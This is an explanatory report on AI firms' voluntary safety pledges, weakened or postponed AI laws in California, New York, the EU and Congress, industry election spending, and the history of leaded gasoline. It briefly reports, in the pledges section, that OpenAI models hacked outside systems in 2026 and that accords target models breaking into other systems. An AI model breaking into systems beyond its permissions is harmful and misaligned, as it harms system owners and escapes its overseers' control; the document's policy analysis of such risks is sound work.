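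Anthropic has done better on the promises that replaced it. It promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and released a long, detailed *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It also aimed to find more ways around its weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did this in October, almost three months early. The work on filters is useful, but Anthropic chose these goals itself, meant them to be achievable and judges whether it has met them, so success shows less than it would if someone else had set them.

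### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it has confirmed the release, judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announces the change publicly. It must also stay more careful than the other developer.

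The logic of OpenAI's exception is reasonable for a single decision. If criminals can already get detailed help with a weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents little harm. But suppose one careless developer blocks half of all dangerous requests and three others block 95%. If all three adopt the exception, each could argue that dropping to 60% adds little risk and still leaves it more careful than the rival. A criminal refused by the careless developer's model could then try three others, each with much weaker safeguards than before. The requirement to announce the change is the most valuable part of the clause because it gives customers and legislators a chance to object before the others follow.

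In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The pledge was specific, but a company also needs computing power for its next model, and nobody outside OpenAI could see how it was used.

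A September 2026 *New York Times* investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

Those hacks changed what some executives were willing to say. In the September essay that called for slower progress, Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law prevents such agreements. Third, those governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by the end of November Amodei reported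 that the evaluators had started work.

Other leaders have supported acting together, with conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would favor a pause if everyone joined it. Sam Altman put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as quoted by Basu. Neither statement obliged a company to slow down.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not join. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control, which cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers as well as models that break into other systems. The accord creates no new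 legal requirements and carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Layer in the accord | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
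| Internal controls on models during training and use | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

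Most of this is cheap for companies of their size, and a journalist could check in January whether each has named an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor was any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies' boards will receive the findings, whereas Wang and colleagues had concluded from the 2023 commitments that companies should publish evidence of what they have done. The agreement also does nothing to slow AI development, which is why Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

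### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of well-known people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, condemned the company in a public statement. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they called it "not a safe AI company", accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and cited its decision in February to drop the promise to pause. They also wanted to limit Anthropic's political influence, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written report on a Swedish news site.

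Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who also signed, went further. According to Techkoll, he claimed that Anthropic is the company most to blame for taking risks with self-improving AI, and that it privately presents this to investors as its competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but that doesn't rule out his claim, since a company can warn of a danger and still expect to profit from it.

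In the essay he published twelve days later, Amodei defended Anthropic's race to the top. He argued that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are so large. He wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

The critics are right about the withdrawn promise, and Anthropic's filing supports their claim that the company is getting close to AI that improves itself. It is harder to show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, because it reports its progress toward such AI in unusual detail, and a company that disclosed less would give critics less to quote. Karnofsky's complaint about how people treat such policies applies here, since executives will learn to promise less if revising a promise brings more blame than never having made one. But promises would be worthless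 if critics ignored every revision, so the sensible course is to judge each change by its reasons and timing, and to ask companies that have promised little why they haven't promised more.

### When safety cost something

Amodei also announced in his November essay that Anthropic had made a sacrifice by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company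 will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

Some news reports describe a different measure from the training delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have done both, but only the training delay has dates that outsiders can hold it to.

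Anthropic's policy did not require the six-week delay, which is long for this industry but much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that a short delay would cost little, or that a more careful company was less likely to suffer a disaster. One day's share price can't show which, but it is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders always push for speed.

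The cost to Anthropic was clearer when it refused the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it lost business there. Its app downloads then surged, so the net cost is uncertain, but the company could not have counted on that surge beforehand.

OpenAI has also delayed a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying the company needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in early August. The delay was short and OpenAI did not charge for the model, so it probably gave up little revenue.

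Anthropic may have made other sacrifices, as Amodei says. But outsiders mostly hear of sacrifices when companies announce them, and they rarely hear of proposed delays that executives rejected.

### Which promises lasted

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish documents such as safety frameworks, accounts of what a model can do and reports on its risks. They have also kept some promises to do specific work, such as Anthropic's pledges on evaluators and on testing its filters. Both kinds of promise cost little compared with training a model, and outsiders can see at least part of the result. OpenAI did not keep its pledge of computing power, which was just as specific but was expensive and hidden from outsiders.

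Promises to stop development have been the least reliable. Anthropic replaced its promise before having to keep it, and OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless. No frontier developer is known to have paused for long because a policy written years earlier required it. The refusal to the Pentagon held up better, perhaps because losing a contract reduces a company's sales but doesn't make its models less competitive, whereas a long pause could leave it behind its rivals.

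Anthropic's training delay shows that a company may slow down even when it has not promised to. However, executives can change a voluntary decision a few months later, and rivals have no reason to base their plans on it.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but large developers can no longer simply drop them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and California and New York then put the idea into law.

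## Why binding AI laws are weakened, postponed or not passed

Before California and New York wrote the companies' safety frameworks into law, each state considered a stricter bill. California's governor vetoed the stricter bill and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor signed the legislature's bill only after negotiating changes. The European Union postponed part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply. In September 2026, a bill to require review of new models failed in the US Senate. Political scientists and economists had developed explanations for outcomes like these long before the first AI bills.

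### Who pays, who benefits and who knows

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose an AI law would cost each of five developers $20 million a year and spare each of ten million residents $50 of harm a year. The law would save residents $500 million and cost developers $100 million, so it would be worth passing. But each developer has reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly any resident will take a day off work to protect $50, especially since the law would protect them even if they did nothing to help pass it.

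In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether few or many people bear the burdens and whether few or many benefit. The AI examples here are not his.

| | Few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Few people pay | Interest-group politics (AI developers must pay publishers for training data) | Entrepreneurial politics (AI developers must test models for dangerous abilities) |
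| Many people pay | Client politics (a tax break for data centers) | Majoritarian politics (taxpayers fund safety research) |

The groups that stand to lose from safety laws are organized, while the people who stand to benefit are not. James Q. Wilson thought such laws could still pass if a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis to make the public care.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and get it in a form that benefits them, such as a licensing rule that keeps out new competitors. His theory implies that developers would help write a safety law, whereas Olson's implies that they would fight it.

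David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Governments may also hold back from regulating without being lobbied. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that businesses punish unwelcome laws by investing less, which raises unemployment and loses the government votes. With AI, governments also fear that regulation would make them lose a race to another country, a belief Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

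All these theories predict laws weaker than their sponsors wanted, so a weak law is no evidence for one theory over another. Comparing the parts legislators cut with the parts they kept is more useful.

### California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares them with New York's RAISE Act and similar measures. The table adds the maximum fines and the rules on release, taken from the bills themselves.

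| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (California, signed September 2025) | RAISE Act before signing | RAISE Act in its final form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations in training and $100 million in computing cost | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
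| Outside audits | Required | Developer discloses whether it used any | Required in the first version | Developer discloses whether it used any |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

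SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The provisions that were dropped would have let the state stop a model or required an outsider to check it. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. No later state bill in the comparison revived the shutdown rule. CSIS concludes that the strictest approaches failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

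Olson's argument would lead one to expect this, and the fines are also consistent with it. At its revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would earn back SB 53's maximum fine in about 16 minutes. Under SB 1047, even the cheapest model covered by the main threshold would have exposed its developer to a $10 million fine, although the bill's percentage-based fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or threatened public safety.

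Governor Gavin Newsom also justified his veto of SB 1047 by writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, which covers fewer developers than SB 1047 would have. An early draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but that provision was also dropped. CSIS estimated in mid-2026 that SB 53 covered only three models: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Newsom's veto message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that Lindblom's mechanism influenced his decision.

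In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the changes to the RAISE Act and signed it in December 2025, the same month President Trump ordered his campaign against state AI laws. Some of the changes made the act stronger. It now defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths instead of 100, and it covers loss of control, which the earlier version left out. The changes also added the 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents.

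These laws only partly support Stigler's argument. Their revenue threshold exempts small developers, so they do little to keep out new competitors, at least directly. But large developers did influence the laws' content, and a law that mostly requires what they already do adds little burden.

Illinois was an exception. In 2026 its legislature approved SB 315 with the compulsory audits that California and New York had dropped. The requirement survived there with the support of OpenAI, one of the companies it would apply to. California then moved partway back towards requiring audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month, setting up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Having certified evaluators will make it easier for the state to require developers to hire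 one.

### Europe postpones one half of its law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both near-term harms and catastrophic risks. Software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school counts as "high-risk", and its makers must test it, document it and provide for human oversight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

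The second set of duties covers more models than the American laws do. It starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the state threshold, and applied to about 18 models in May 2026, by CSIS's figures. The EU's AI Office can also add smaller models it considers dangerous, coverage that Newsom had said SB 1047 lacked. A developer that breaches these duties can be fined 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that is $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum fine.

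The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaches a year later. The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but on July 27 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed most of them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed duties on AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

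The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. These standards describe in detail how a company can show that its software complies, and a maker of hiring software can't follow an unfinished standard. This resembles the difficulty Collingridge described, since legislators had set duties before anyone knew exactly how to test for them. But the Commission also presented the amendment as part of a drive to make European companies more competitive, so fear of falling behind probably contributed. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the technical explanation will be much less convincing.

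Olson's theory may explain why the postponement affected the high-risk duties but not the general-purpose ones. The high-risk duties fall on banks, employers, software firms and medical device makers in every member state. The general-purpose duties fall mostly on a few American companies, which employ far fewer European voters.

Those companies still won some concessions. A voluntary code of practice details their duties. It requires outside evaluation but excuses developers whose model resembles one already considered safe, or who can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry objected that even this requirement went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting of part of the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

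### Washington tries to override the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. This result counts against Olson's theory, since a few developers stood to gain a great deal while the harm would have been spread across the public. But the ban also had organized opponents, including governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups.

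The administration then tried to get the same result without Congress. Besides the lawsuits, Trump's December 2025 order threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much a state needs the money.

By mid-2026, the leading proposals combined new federal safety rules with an override of state laws. OpenAI suggested one in June, which Khan (2026) examines line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under this proposal, Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and stop states from regulating the same risks. CAISI, the federal testing office, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could release its model without the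 evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline.

Khan's chief concern is that the country could lose working state laws years before the federal system is ready. Congress could override state laws immediately, but nobody yet has an agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. Khan also points out that the plan defines safety so narrowly that it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, and doesn't explain which rules would cover them.

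In September, senators were negotiating a stronger version that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while still overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The two main negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

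On September 29, the day AI companies signed the White House Accord, Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. It would require frontier developers to give the board access to each model at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

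Warner sought unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Cruz objected, arguing that the bill gave the board too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal law to address the "patchwork" of state laws as well. He also described AI as a race with China. Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked a similar request from John Kennedy, a Republican, for his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy's bill revived the idea of a shutdown rule, which had helped defeat SB 1047 two years earlier.

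One objection was enough to block each bill, so neither failure shows that most senators opposed them. The stalled committee talks are better evidence of the obstacle. Many Republicans won't accept a federal safety law that leaves state laws in place, and a proposal to override state laws without a federal safety law had already failed by 98 votes.

Industry opposition can't be the whole explanation either, because by then industry leaders were publicly asking for regulation, as PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports. A company gives up nothing by asking for regulation in general, and the companies disagree about terms. For example, an evaluator could stop a release under Amodei's proposal but not under OpenAI's. But the lack of a law also creates legal risk for developers. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in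 September, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A law that required everyone to slow down would largely remove that risk.

The federal process is the best evidence for Stigler's view. In August the White House briefed leading AI companies on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the process who said only a handful of companies were in the room. The system appears to leave out models that anyone can download. Some makers of these models fear customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies, while others think the exemption will help them catch up. It is too early to tell which will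 happen, but the large companies were told rules that their smaller rivals could only guess at.

### Were the rules simply bad?

Legislators sometimes cut a rule because it is unclear or costs too much for what it achieves. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. An earlier version of the RAISE Act singled out models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just made a powerful model that way. But a developer who reached the same result by another technique would have escaped the rule, so New York lost little by dropping it.

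Vague terms can also keep a law from working after it passes. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. An AI law that requires reports of every "critical safety incident" could have the same problem.

When California and New York dropped their requirements for outside audits, there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards, so the audits might have produced expensive reports of little value. That was a reason to delay the requirement, as Illinois did by starting audits in 2028, rather than to remove it.

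Poor drafting is a weaker explanation for the smaller fines. Cutting New York's maximum from $10 million to $1 million saves nothing for a developer that obeys the law. A company might reasonably fear a large fine under a vague rule it had honestly tried to follow, but the sensible correction would be to clarify the rule. New York also removed the act's protection for whistleblowers, which CSIS describes as cheap and highly effective. The state's general labor law already protects many employees who report public dangers, so the loss may be smaller than it looks. Poor drafting therefore explains some of the cuts to who and what the bills covered, but pressure from developers, or the fear of driving them away, better explains the smaller penalties.

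### Do near-term or catastrophic harms get better laws?

Neither kind of harm has a consistent advantage.

| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | In force, without compulsory audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic | Applies from January 2027, with lower fines |
| EU duties on the most capable models | Mostly catastrophic | In force |
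| Warner's Senate bill | Mostly catastrophic | Blocked in September |
| EU duties on high-risk software | Near-term | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's law on high-stakes decisions | Near-term | Replaced by a weaker law before it took effect |
| California's SB 1119 on companion chatbots | Near-term | Signed in September, with compulsory audits |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Near-term | In force since December 2 |

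Broad laws against AI discrimination have had the least success. They affect thousands of ordinary businesses, and the people they protect seldom campaign for them because rejected applicants rarely know that software was responsible.

Laws that protect children have done best. Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety in a single month, according to Lau and colleagues. One of them, SB 1119, requires companion chatbots to have crisis procedures and parental controls, and requires their operators to pass outside audits of child safety. California therefore requires outside audits for companion chatbots but not for models capable of helping with a bioweapon. Bereaved parents can testify about what happened, which gives Wilson's advocate a crisis to use. The EU's new ban on apps that make fake nude images is a similar case. The amendment that created the ban also postponed the high-risk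 duties.

Even in California, some bills on near-term AI harms fail despite having sympathetic supporters. Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which requires a manager to take part in firing and discipline decisions instead of leaving them to AI alone. He vetoed a bill to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI, which would have limited how much money employers could save.

Laws on catastrophic risk fall between these extremes. They are easier to pass because they affect only a few companies, but the lack of victims so far also makes them easier to weaken. The hacking incidents of 2026 were something like a crisis, and senators of both parties proposed binding rules within months. A worse incident might push Congress to act faster, though a law written in a panic could have the drafting faults that helped to weaken earlier ones.

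### What the industry spent on the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to Congress. Their super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Some reports give a larger figure of $250 million, which includes $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

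The AI money came from both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides the states. The founders of the investment firm a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organization, and Amodei gave $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also given money on condition that none of it goes to elections.

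According to White's tracker at Citation Needed, the Leading the Future network has spent $37.6 million and Public First's network has spent $23.3 million, though the two counts may not be from the same day. Smaller groups on both sides spent additional money. In late June, the side that favors safety rules was ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

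Much of that early money went into the New York City congressional primary in which Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation. Other legislators may still have learned from the race that sponsoring an AI law attracts well-funded opposition.

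After that the industry avoided close races. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of its direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of the rest of Leading the Future's money for November went to safe seats, where a win is weak evidence that the spending mattered. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina it had spent $509,000 to help a Republican win her primary. She then lost to a Democrat after a group that favors stronger rules spent $612,000 against her, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. In Colorado, Public First's network opposed a Republican congressman, who lost his seat.

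These results are a poor guide to what voters think of AI laws. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is more direct evidence of hostility to the industry, but those measures concern local land, water and electricity more than the safety of models.

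Campaign money also can't explain the earliest defeat. Leading the Future began in August 2025, almost a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so any industry influence on that decision came through lobbying and the threat of lost investment. Election spending probably matters most before a vote, when legislators wonder whether they will be targeted next. White argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence depends on this fear and that its losses in November will reduce it. The same should apply to the AI industry. Sam Altman had already said in October that its political money was clearly not working.

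The election changes the prospects for a federal law, but perhaps only slightly. Cruz will lose his committee chair in January, but any one senator can still block a request like Warner's, and Trump, who can veto a bill, has said he opposes robust regulation.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a weakened law is worse than no law, contrary to what supporters of such laws usually argue. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. Each can spend money on the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

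A weak safety rule can make a product less safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Without any law, the developer brings the system to a safety level of 50 and the specialist raises it to 60. The legislature then requires specialists, but not developers, to reach at least 55. Although the product already exceeds that minimum, the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 55 however unsafe the system is on delivery. The developer can therefore save money by delivering a system at 35 and leaving the rest to the specialist. The specialist spends more than before and stops at 55, so the public gets a less safe product than it had without the law.

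The legal minimum guarantees that the specialist will do the work the developer leaves undone. Without the law, a specialist that received a worse system might deliver a worse product, and both companies would lose revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari find that a stronger standard on both companies can avoid the problem, and can even leave both better off, because each can then count on the other to do its share.

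In the model, safety is a single quantity that either company can supply, which is plausible for bias in hiring software but not for the theft of an AI model or its escape from its operators. The model applies more to the popular advice to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. If a legislature followed this advice and then, under pressure from employers, set a low standard for hiring software, the law could make that software more likely to reject people unfairly. The model is not an argument against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws put their duties on the developer.

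## Earlier technologies in which safeguards came late or gave way

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to measure the harm from weakening or postponing them, but historians and official investigators have assessed such harm for older technologies. Makers of leaded gasoline kept selling a known poison for decades. Carmakers believed that buyers would not pay for safety. Boeing certified much of its own 737 MAX, and Congress refused to regulate financial derivatives while the market was booming. These cases illustrate several ways safeguards fail, but because they are famous failures, they can't show how often it happens.

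### Leaded gasoline

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline prevented engine knock, the badly timed burning that limits an engine's power. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere warned the company, and how the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a "serious menace to public health". Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. A month later, Midgley calculated that it could bring in $36 million a year.

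In October 1924, workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Other men had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, put the total at 11 to 15, and one of Kovarik's tallies is at least 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

On May 5, 1925, the additive's sellers voluntarily suspended sales, and two weeks later the surgeon general held a one-day conference. A Standard Oil executive called the additive "a gift from heaven", and GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, suggested that no other method would work for most gasoline. GM's laboratory had studied alcohol as an alternative for years, and Midgley had privately called it the fuel of the future. Henderson told the conference that the government had full legal power over food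 but none over gasoline. The surgeon general could not ban the additive, or even spend public money investigating it, without an act of Congress.

The surgeon general then appointed a committee of scientists and asked for an answer by January. Its report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926), found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that states regulated the fuel. The committee also warned that it had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might prove more dangerous, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The investigation did lapse, sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

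For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had founded to sell the additive. He taught that lead in the body was natural and was harmless below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. Doctors used that figure until 1980. Henderson had predicted much of this in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his warning that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

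The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination everywhere while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that the northern hemisphere's air held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding as a result, but other sources supported him, and ice cores later confirmed his findings.

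The need to protect catalytic converters, rather than health, first forced lead out of gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers planned to meet the requirement with converters, which lead ruins. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wrote a rule limiting lead in gasoline to protect health. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Hanson and Bridbord recall that they were given the task as new, young employees mainly because nobody else was available. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw out the limits in 1974. The full court restored them in 1976, ruling that the agency could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm.

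EPA (1985) later cut the limit from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, starting in 1986. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, its economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) estimated that the cut would cost refiners $608 million in its first year and bring benefits of $1.9 billion, or $7.8 billion if they included new evidence that lead raised men's blood pressure. The average level of lead in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, according to Kovarik.

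The delay did lasting damage. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood as small children, and that lead had lowered IQ by an average of 2.6 points per person across the population. Some of this lead came from paint, pipes and food cans, and Schwartz and colleagues attributed about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to gasoline. McFarland and colleagues had no national blood samples from before 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from fuel sales.

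Other countries took longer. In the 1990s Octel, a producer of the additive, ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded fuel. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) by UNEP, the United Nations' environment program. UNEP credits the worldwide ban with preventing 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion every year. The dollar figure comes from a single 2010 study, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, and includes indirect benefits such as lower crime, so it is much less certain than the fall in children's blood lead.

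### Cars and the claim that safety doesn't sell

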